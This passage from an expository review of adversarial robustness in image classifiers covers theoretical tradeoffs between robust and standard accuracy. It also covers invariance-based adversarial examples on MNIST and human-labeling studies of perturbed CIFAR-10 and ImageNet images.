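Yang and colleagues argued that real image datasets lack the overlap on which the impossibility results depend. Perturbations of size ε can turn two images into the same picture only if the images are at most 2ε apart. The researchers therefore measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a part of ImageNet regrouped into a few broad classes).

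| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, once one leaves out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures.

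Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier has 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at any budget below *r*. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by *r*, and returns the class with the lowest score. Moving an input by some amount changes its distance to anything else by at most that amount, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/*r*.

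Suppose the distance of 0.212 holds for all possible CIFAR-10 photographs. A cat photograph is then at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least 0.212 from the set of dogs. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from the dogs, so the answer is still "cat".

Building this classifier requires the complete set of possible cat photographs, which amounts to already knowing the correct answers. If we can measure distances only to the photographs in a training set, a new cat photograph may well be closer to one of a dog than to any of a cat. The theorem shows that a smooth and accurate classifier exists if the classes are separated, but it gives no practical way to find one.

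The measurements also cover a finite set of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if closer pairs exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets and so should not reduce accuracy there. Zhang and Sun's cap for CIFAR-10 is far below 100% because they assumed that each class also spreads into the space around its known images.

A perturbation within the robustness budget can also change an image's correct label, even when the classes are widely separated. MNIST training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the common budget of 0.3. Yet people sometimes read a digit altered by 0.3 as a different digit. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.737 means only that at least one pixel differs by that much, and a person may see a new digit long before the image matches any training example of that digit. On such an image, the distance-based classifier returns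 the old label and makes an invariance error, even though its robust accuracy is perfect.

### How limited data create a cost

If accurate and robust classifiers exist for these datasets, training should be able to approach them. Yang and colleagues found that training does so only on the training images. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Its standard accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images.

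They tried dropout, a common remedy for this kind of gap, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised a TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. At least part of the original loss therefore came from the training method.

It is not obvious why robust training needs more data, because an altered input whose correct label is unchanged gives the model another correct example to learn from. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how adding correct examples can make a model's predictions worse.

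Suppose a linear model predicts a number from three measurements, and the true weights of the first two are 4 and 0. The only training example has a third measurement of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it determines only the third weight. Many training methods choose the smallest weights that fit the data, so they set the first two to 0. Adding a correct example whose first two measurements are both 1 requires the first two weights to add up to 4, and the smallest such weights are 2 and 2. The error in the first weight falls from 4 to 2, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 2.

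Whether this helps depends on how much each measurement varies. If both have a variance of 1, the average squared error falls from 16 to 8. If the second instead has a variance of 10, the error rises to 44 (4 + 40). The training method divided the correction evenly because it had no information about which measurement mattered more.

Unlabeled inputs supply that information, because measuring their variance doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. Robust self-training, an earlier method that Raghunathan and colleagues analyzed, trains an ordinary model, uses it to label these inputs, and then trains a robust model on all the data. In the linear example, this amounts to fitting the new fact while changing the ordinary model's predictions as little as possible. The weights become about 3.6 and 0.4, and the error falls to 1.5.

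Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear models with noiseless data and unlimited unlabeled inputs, this procedure never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its standard error. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, so they tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
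|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabeled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

In comparisons between methods that used the same data, the unlabeled images reduced adversarial training's loss in standard accuracy from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6, so more than half of the loss remained. For small rotations and shifts of the image, robust training had already raised standard accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, so there was no loss to reduce.

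The effect of adding labeled data is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training helps standard accuracy when examples are scarce, especially on MNIST, and hurts it when they are plentiful. Both patterns can occur in the same setting. In a theoretical study by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, the loss first grows and then shrinks as data is added, if the perturbations are small. When perturbations are large enough to change the correct label, the loss remains even with infinite data.

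### How far the boundary moves

Real classes may overlap slightly but still be easier to separate than those in the artificial examples. Morris and colleagues studied this case by asking how far a robust classifier's decision boundary can lie from the Bayes classifier's. They considered two classes and a classifier that can assign any region of the input space to either class, and they chose the regions that minimize original-label error.

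The theorem assumes that the more probable class becomes clearly more probable as one moves away from the Bayes boundary. Within any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the robust region and the Bayes region is then at most a constant times √ε. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, with no corners, the distance is at most a constant times ε. Both constants depend on the data. For ε = 0.01, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.01 times their constants. An earlier bound had the rate ε to the power 1/(*d* + 2), where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For the same ε and *d* = 10, that rate is 0.68, so the earlier bound gives very little information.

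The square root comes from corners in the boundary between classes. A perturbation can change the answer only near the boundary, so robust error grows roughly with ε times the boundary's length, and a classifier can reduce it by shortening the boundary. Suppose the correct region comes to a point and the classifier rounds off the tip at a scale *r*. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to *r* and removes about ε*r* of error. The mislabeled tip has an area of about *r*², and the difference in probability between the classes there is about *r*, so the rounding adds about *r*³ of error. The two effects balance when *r* is about √ε. A smooth boundary has no tip to remove. Moving a round boundary inward by *r* also removes about ε*r* of error, but it adds about *r*² because it mislabels a whole strip of width *r*, so the effects balance when *r* is about ε.

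Standard accuracy falls less than these distances suggest. Inputs near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so mislabeling them adds few errors. A shift of order √ε lowers standard accuracy by at most order ε, and a shift of order ε lowers it by at most order ε².

The theorem is compatible with the result of Tsipras and colleagues because the two use different budgets, not because of linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues fix the data and let the budget shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues choose a budget as large as the distance between the two classes' average weak features. In the interval example, ignoring a narrow "positive" strip stops helping once the budget falls below a quarter of the strip's width. At larger budgets, the theorem's bound guarantees nothing, because its constant is unspecified and the proof makes it large enough to allow any error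 within the region.

A trained classifier also has only a finite number of examples. Morris and colleagues proved that their rates still hold, with high probability, if the number of examples is at least about

$$n \approx \varepsilon^{-Cd},$$

with *C* between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1, *d* = 10 and *C* = 2, this is 0.1 to the power −20, or 10²⁰ examples. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images with 784 dimensions each. The number is so large because the proof needs examples within about ε², or 0.01, of every point. If each of ten dimensions runs from 0 to 1, dividing it into steps of 0.01 gives 100 steps per dimension and 100¹⁰ cells to fill.

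With *C* = 1.5, which is enough for the √ε rate, the requirement is still 10¹⁵. Morris and colleagues expect that a better proof could lower it to about log(1/ε)/ε^*d*, which is 23 billion here. Their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and real images may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. But the theorem guarantees nothing about image classifiers trained on existing datasets.

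### How large a smooth model must be

Smooth fitting also places demands on the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit *n* training examples with *d* dimensions each. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about *n* adjustable numbers, called parameters, to fit *n* examples. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about *nd*. More generally, if a model with *m* parameters fits noisy labels more closely than the noise allows any rule to predict new ones, its Lipschitz constant *L* satisfies, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

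$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{m}}.$$

For 60,000 examples with 100 dimensions each, a model with 60,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. With 100 times as many parameters, the minimum falls to about 1.

The proof uses a property related to isoperimetry. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant *L* takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. The probability that such a function matches *n* random labels is therefore at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²), where *d* is the input dimension. A model with *m* parameters can represent roughly exp(*m*) meaningfully different functions, so one of them can be expected to fit only if *m* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

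Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, though they call their estimate highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law predicts that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters if the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, it predicts 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Robust networks might therefore lose some of their accuracy because they are too small.

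The law depends on its assumptions. If the labels have no noise, a small smooth model may fit them perfectly. If they do, an engineer can stop training before the model starts to fit the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data distribution and finds that about *n* parameters may be enough in general.

Fitting the training data smoothly also doesn't guarantee robustness on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with a smooth bump at each training example and be zero everywhere else. They call the connection to new inputs a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a smooth model that fits noisy labels can look much more robust than it is. Suppose label noise keeps squared error on new inputs at 0.25 or above, the model's squared error on the training data is 0.01,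 and a perturbation can change its output by at most 0.2. Its squared error is then at most (0.1 + 0.2)², or 0.09, on perturbed training inputs, but at least 0.25 on perturbed new inputs.

### Which conditions decide the matter

The main results differ in what a perturbation can do to an input, how flexible the classifier is and how much data it has.

| Result | What a perturbation can do | Classifier | Data | Cost in accuracy |
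|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Give the weak features the other class's distribution | Any | Unlimited | Unavoidable |
| Zhang and colleagues, stripes | Reach the other label from every input | Any | Unlimited | Unavoidable |
| Nakkiran, rounding example | Shift features by an amount that rounding removes | Linear | Unlimited | Disappears with a richer model |
| Yang and colleagues | Never reach halfway to another class | Any | Complete knowledge of the classes | None |
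| Raghunathan and colleagues | Leave the correct output unchanged | Linear, includes the true rule | Limited | Disappears with enough unlabeled data |
| Morris and colleagues | Cross the boundary from nearby inputs | Any | Unlimited, or about ε^(−*Cd*) examples | Small for small ε |

Engineers can change the classifier and the data. If a larger network or more unlabeled examples recover the lost accuracy, the loss was avoidable. Training can't change separation, which depends on the task and the chosen distance. On CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that much of the loss was avoidable, because unlabeled images recovered several points of standard accuracy while robust accuracy also rose. It is unknown how much of the remaining 4.6-point loss is avoidable.

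Every robustness measure in the table counts an error when the answer for a perturbed input differs from the original label or output, so a model can score high on both standard and robust accuracy and still make invariance errors.

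## Digit classifiers that keep their answer when the digit changes

By 2019, the best classifiers of MNIST's handwritten digits had a robust accuracy of around 90% when every pixel could change by up to 0.3. Many researchers considered robustness on MNIST nearly solved. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 then showed that these classifiers often kept their answer after a small change turned one digit into another.

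### The first demonstrations

Excessive invariance also occurs in networks without robust training, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* when they allowed changes of any size. They built a network that can run backwards, so they could reconstruct an image from the network's internal numbers. A few of these numbers are the scores that determine the label, and the rest don't affect it. When they combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another, the resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. On ImageNet, this meant the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. A similar attack worked on a standard network.

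Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then asked whether robust training makes the problem worse. They first considered an artificial task in which every point has 500 coordinates and lies at distance 1 or 1.3 from the origin. The correct label depends on the distance. Their classifier uses only 490 coordinates but labels almost all test points correctly, because the other ten usually contribute little to the distance.

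Increasing only the ten unused coordinates of a point at distance 1 until its distance is 1.3 produces an invariance error, because the classifier's answer cannot change even though the correct label does. For a typical point, this takes a change of about 0.7. This attack doesn't work on points that start at distance 1.3. Those points have sensitivity errors instead, because shrinking the 490 used coordinates and enlarging the other ten can change the classifier's answer while the distance, and therefore the correct label, stays the same. A test for only one type of error would miss the other.

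A second example, with real digits, is a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before it chooses a label. Rounding made Nakkiran's artificial classifier robust without any loss of accuracy, and it lowers accuracy only slightly on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white. But with a budget of 0.4, someone can draw a new stroke in gray on the black background. Rounding erases the stroke even though a person can see it, so a 1 and a 4 can become identical to the classifier.

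### How to change a digit within the budget

To test trained networks for invariance errors, researchers need images that have changed only slightly but show a different digit. Jacobsen and colleagues developed an automatic method for making them, and the same five researchers used it in their larger study (Tramèr et al., 2020).

The method starts with a test image, such as an 8, and takes the training images of all other digits. It rotates these by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slants them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. These changes rarely affect which digit a person reads. The method then picks the altered image closest to the 8, perhaps a 3, and applies part of the difference between the two images to the 8.

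Which part to apply depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ, regardless of how much. The method keeps only the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range and groups them into clusters. In one example, the 8 and the 3 differed in three clusters. Each cluster can be applied or left out, which gives eight candidate images, and changing one cluster was enough to produce a 3. To avoid showing every candidate to people, the method uses an image-generating network to estimate how plausible each one is as a digit. This selection halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful alterations changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

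For an ℓ∞ budget, the method moves every pixel toward its value in the target image by at most ε. If ε is 0.3, a black pixel (0) that is white (1) in the target becomes 0.3, and a white pixel that is black in the target becomes 0.7. The method also limits targets to digits that give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1.

None of these steps uses the classifier under test, so the researchers could test every network on the same images and needed fewer human labels.

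### Which digits people saw

Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 randomly chosen test images with the automatic method. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labeled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labeled the image chose the same new digit. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% of people agreed on the other two.

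| Alteration | Share of images whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figures of 55% and 21% are probably somewhat too high for the 70% rule. For the ℓ0 images, the paper reports 55 with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. The 2019 paper, which appears to describe the same study, reports 48 images with a new label, which would make the total 100. For ℓ∞ it reports 14 instead of 21. The higher figures may include images for which a new digit was the most common answer but did not reach 70%.

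The results depend heavily on the perturbation budget. Even a person who edited the images by hand changed the label of only about a quarter of them at 0.3, but almost nine tenths at 0.4. Requiring a classifier to keep the original label is therefore wrong somewhere in the ball around a substantial minority of MNIST images at 0.3, and around most of them at 0.4.

Researchers still use the budget of 0.3. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a one-step attack with this budget reduced an undefended network's accuracy on MNIST from 98.6% to 1.7%, measured against the original labels.

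### How the classifiers answered

Tramèr and colleagues took the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit and measured how often each network also gave that digit. They tested an undefended network and five robust ones. Two of the robust networks came from adversarial training. ABS compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white. The fifth, called ℓ0-sparse here, filters out changes to small numbers of pixels. The table also gives each network's ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct.

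| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ0 | Agreement, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-sparse | 8% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 at 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All six networks labeled 99% of the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, every robust network agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. The two networks with the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy never gave the new digit on the images altered by 0.3. Agreement was generally lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a network's output, and the table includes only images in which people already saw a new digit.

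The samples are small. The comparison at 0.3 uses only 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is 7 images. The results also depend on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images. ABS and the network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 did slightly better than that network on the ℓ0 images, so the 2019 paper's evidence that robust training causes invariance errors was mixed.

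### Why agreement falls as the training budget grows

A better test varies only the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Robust accuracy against perturbations of 0.3 was 0% for a training budget of 0.1, 6% for 0.2 and 92% for 0.3. As the budget grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Networks trained against a related type of perturbation showed the same pattern on the ℓ0 images.

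These classifiers keep their answer partly because adversarial training gives every altered image the label of the original. If the allowed alterations are large enough to turn a 3 into an image that people read as a 5, training penalizes the network for answering "5".

This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also fell at budgets that rarely change a digit. Networks trained at 0.1 already made more invariance errors than the undefended network. Training at 0.2 gave almost no protection against worst-case perturbations of 0.3 but increased invariance errors on digits altered by that amount.

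The difference probably comes from how the two attacks work. A sensitivity attack searches many directions and succeeds if the network is weak in any one of them, while an invariance attack follows a single path from one digit toward another. A network that has learned to keep its answer along the first part of that path will tend to switch later, even if it remains weak in other directions. If so, a smaller budget reduces invariance errors but still leaves more of them than an undefended network makes.

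### A valid proof and a wrong answer

Certified robustness does not prevent these errors. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network whose robustness they could prove efficiently. The basic method replaces each pixel with a range. If ε is 0.4, a pixel of 0.5 becomes the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The method then calculates, layer by layer, the range that each number inside the network can take. If these ranges guarantee that the original digit's score stays above all others, no perturbation of up to ε per pixel can change the label. Training increases this guaranteed lead, with the help of a second method that gives tighter bounds.

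At a budget of 0.4, the proof failed for 12.06% of the MNIST test images. The network's certified robust accuracy was therefore almost 88%, though Tramèr and colleagues give it as 87%. They ran the network on all 100 automatically altered images at that budget, including those that people still read as the original digit. It returned the original label for 96% of the images, but its labels matched people's labels for 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 images altered by hand, its labels matched people's for 12%.

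Most of the agreement came from images where the alteration had failed to change the digit. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, leaving 63% and 12% where the alteration failed. The network departed from the original label on only 4 of the automatic images, so it gave the correct new digit on at most 4. Agreement was lower on the handmade images because more of them showed a different digit.

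The proof itself contains no mistake, but it covers only the network's label and not the correct one.

Robust training does not make networks more invariant in every sense. Two images can share the same highest-scoring label while their other scores differ greatly. Tramèr and colleagues note earlier work showing that two images of different classes are harder to match in all their scores on a robust network than on a standard one. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found something similar for networks trained on photographs. The image changes that left a robust network's response intact were, on average, easier to interpret than those for a standard network.

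### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A network can confuse an altered digit with the original and still label 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how datasets are cleaned up. MNIST digits are centered, upright, and almost pure black and white. Training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, so none of them conflicts with a requirement to keep the label constant within 0.4. Even an infinitely large dataset of such digits might contain nothing like the altered ones.

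This separation explains how a network can fit the training images. To do well on new images, the network also needs features that predict the label and change little under large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. One example is the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum brightness. In MNIST, this count predicts 8s fairly well, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 don't affect it much because few pixels are near the halfway point. It would probably predict them poorly if the dataset included digits of every size and thickness.

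They also described the problem with a small mathematical model. A hidden value *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first two features of each input are

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \frac{1 + 1/k}{2} \\ -z & \text{with probability } \frac{1 - 1/k}{2} \end{cases}$$

Each of the remaining *d* features follows a bell curve with mean *z*/√*d* and variance *k*. The correct label is the sign of *x*₁. The variance *k* measures how messy the data are. In the real world, *k* might be 100, and *x*₂ then matches the correct label only 50.5% of the time. Cleaning the data lowers *k* to 1 + α, where α is small. If α is 0.1, *x*₂ matches the correct label 95.5% of the time.

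A classifier that returns the sign of *x*₂ keeps a robust accuracy of about 95%, because *x*₂ is always +1 or −1 and a perturbation of 0.99 cannot reverse its sign. But *x*₁ is always +0.5 or −0.5, so a perturbation of the same size can always reverse the correct label. For an input with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 1, changing *x*₁ to −0.4 makes the correct label −1, while the classifier still returns +1. An attacker who is allowed to change the correct label can therefore make this classifier wrong on every input, despite its high robust accuracy.

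The paper also uses this model to argue that the most accurate classifier on cleaned-up data makes sensitivity errors, because it relies on the *d* weak features. That does not follow from the formulas. The first feature reveals *z* exactly, so the best classifier can ignore all the others, even if a few labels in the data are wrong. The argument would hold only if the first feature were hard to learn, which Tramèr and colleagues mention as an alternative.

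Jacobsen and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that a network can learn to rely on an easy feature instead of the digit. They added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the correct label. An ordinary network trained on these images made no errors on them, but it mislabeled 73.8% of test images without the extra pixel, although the digits were legible.

Invariance errors may be especially easy to find on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was then the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. Their automatic attack also works only where comparing images pixel by pixel makes sense. But similar errors occur with very different data. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studied classifiers that label items partly by their links to other items. It used artificial data, for which one can calculate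 the correct label after a change. In one setting, an attacker could change up to two more links than an item had, and some change within that limit altered the correct label for 99.4% of the test items.

### Training against both kinds of error

The first remedy, from Jacobsen and colleagues, was a new training objective. They argued that the standard one rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. They added a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the internal numbers that the main decision doesn't use. The main network is trained to make this impossible, so it has to move the relevant information into its scores. On the digits without the extra pixel, this reduced their reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%. They didn't combine the method with adversarial training.

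Tramèr and colleagues tried data augmentation, which adds altered, correctly labeled copies of the training images. In their mathematical model, randomizing every feature except *x*₁ would force a classifier to use *x*₁. For digits, they slightly rotated and shifted each image before adding the worst perturbation they could find. This made high robust accuracy harder to reach at large perturbation budgets, which is desirable when those budgets allow the digit itself to change. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

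A more direct approach is to put changed digits into the training data with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using 500 automatically altered MNIST images, which ten people had relabeled. They tested the networks on the ordinary test set, on 100 images with perturbations of up to 0.3, and on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

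| Training | Unaltered images | Perturbed images, original label | Changed digits, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then changed digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the changed digits after adversarial training undid much of the protection against perturbations. Training on perturbed images and changed digits together gave a better balance, though adversarial training alone was still best on perturbed images and ordinary training was best on changed digits. Against a mixture of the two attacks, the combined method had the highest average accuracy when changed digits made up between 43% and 90% of the mixture.

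The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with labels from the attack algorithm instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. Results also fluctuated during training. The combined method at one point reached 87% on perturbed images and 76% on changed digits, but choosing the best point by its test results overstates how well a network will do on new images. The experiment used only 500 changed digits for training and 100 for testing, so it shows that the balance can improve but not by how much.

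Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, reported a smaller gain. They added penalties based on the distances between the network's internal representations of images. Accuracy on changed digits rose from 85.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy on perturbed images stayed at about 99%. When they penalized only sensitivity errors, accuracy on changed digits fell to 82.5%. These results are preliminary because the perturbations came from a weak one-step attack and the paper reports no human labeling of the changed digits.

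Human labels are unnecessary when one can calculate the correct output for an altered image. Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, trained networks to find the corners of a cube in 41-by-41-pixel pictures. For any altered picture, Avrutskiy defined the correct answer as the cube whose own picture is closest to it. A formula generates the pictures, so one can calculate how this answer should change with any small change to the picture. Avrutskiy trained the network to match that change instead of keeping its output constant. The network was twice as robust and five times as accurate as the best one trained for constant output, and larger networks did even better. The method requires a smooth mathematical description of all the possible pictures, which is available for a cube but not for handwriting.

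## Photographs: how large a perturbation still leaves the label unchanged

Some handwritten digits turn into others at a budget of 0.3, about ten times what researchers allow for photographs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Requiring a constant label at these sizes does harm only if so small a change can alter what a photograph shows, which sometimes happens on CIFAR-10.

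### Two changes of the same size

Besides turning a hermit crab into a strawberry, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so any ℓ2 limit large enough to allow the noise also allows the pineapple.

The two changes can be the same size because ℓ2 distance adds up squared changes over the whole image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel contains 150,528 numbers. A distance of 19 can come from changing every number by about 12 of 255 brightness steps, or from changing only the bird's pixels by enough to repaint the bird.

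Smaller objects can be replaced with smaller perturbations. If the new object differs from the old one by 30% of the brightness range in every color value, replacing an object of 100 by 100 pixels takes an ℓ2 distance of 52, while replacing one of 20 by 20 pixels takes only 10.4. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the conflict will arise in any image dataset that contains small objects. However, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is far too small for this, since by the same arithmetic it is only enough to replace about one pixel.

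An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so 4/255 rules out replacing a high-contrast object of any size but allows a faint pattern across the whole image. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pattern of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect.

### What people see at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

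Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 71% after years of work. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss, the error measure that training minimizes. For images of perfect quality, the formula is

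$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the dataset grow. *E* is the loss that remains, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas also indicate how to split a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues used them to train a network that reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time, and a standard accuracy of 93.68%. The training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

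They next examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the record network had mislabeled under a standard set of attacks. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can describe images, labeled the attacked versions. The people gave the original label to about 64% of them, and GPT-4 to 44%. On average, the people were 25% less accurate on these than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their robust accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

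Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

| | All images | Without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

About 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, were deceptive: most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object. So for about 7% of the test set, the label that the benchmark counted as correct no longer fitted the picture. The other 1,902 misclassified images were still recognizable, so 72% of the network's recorded errors were real.

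All three people belonged to the research team and judged images made to fool one network, so the close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be a coincidence. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images could grow as networks improve. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports informal support from a lecture audience that saw two images altered by 8/255 and, choosing from a short list of classes, picked the same wrong ones as the model.

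In April 2026, the 2024 record still stood on RobustBench. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, was second with 73.10%, down from 75.28% before researchers tried stronger attacks. The next three networks scored 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. A network could score close to 100% only by returning the original label for pictures in which people no longer see the original object.

### Budgets of 32/255

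Some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist perturbations of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that such networks are already too invariant. They cite earlier work in which perturbations of 32/255 gradually turned images of one class into another, and a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labelers.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured what attacks of different sizes exploit. They attacked an adversarially trained network and ran the images that fooled it through four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the average output of the four barely moved, the attack had exploited a flaw peculiar to the first network, but if it moved a lot, the attack had altered features that all the networks use to recognize the classes. The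 last column of the table gives the share of successful attacks that moved the average output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes.

| Attack budget | Robust accuracy | Attacks that mainly exploited one network's flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

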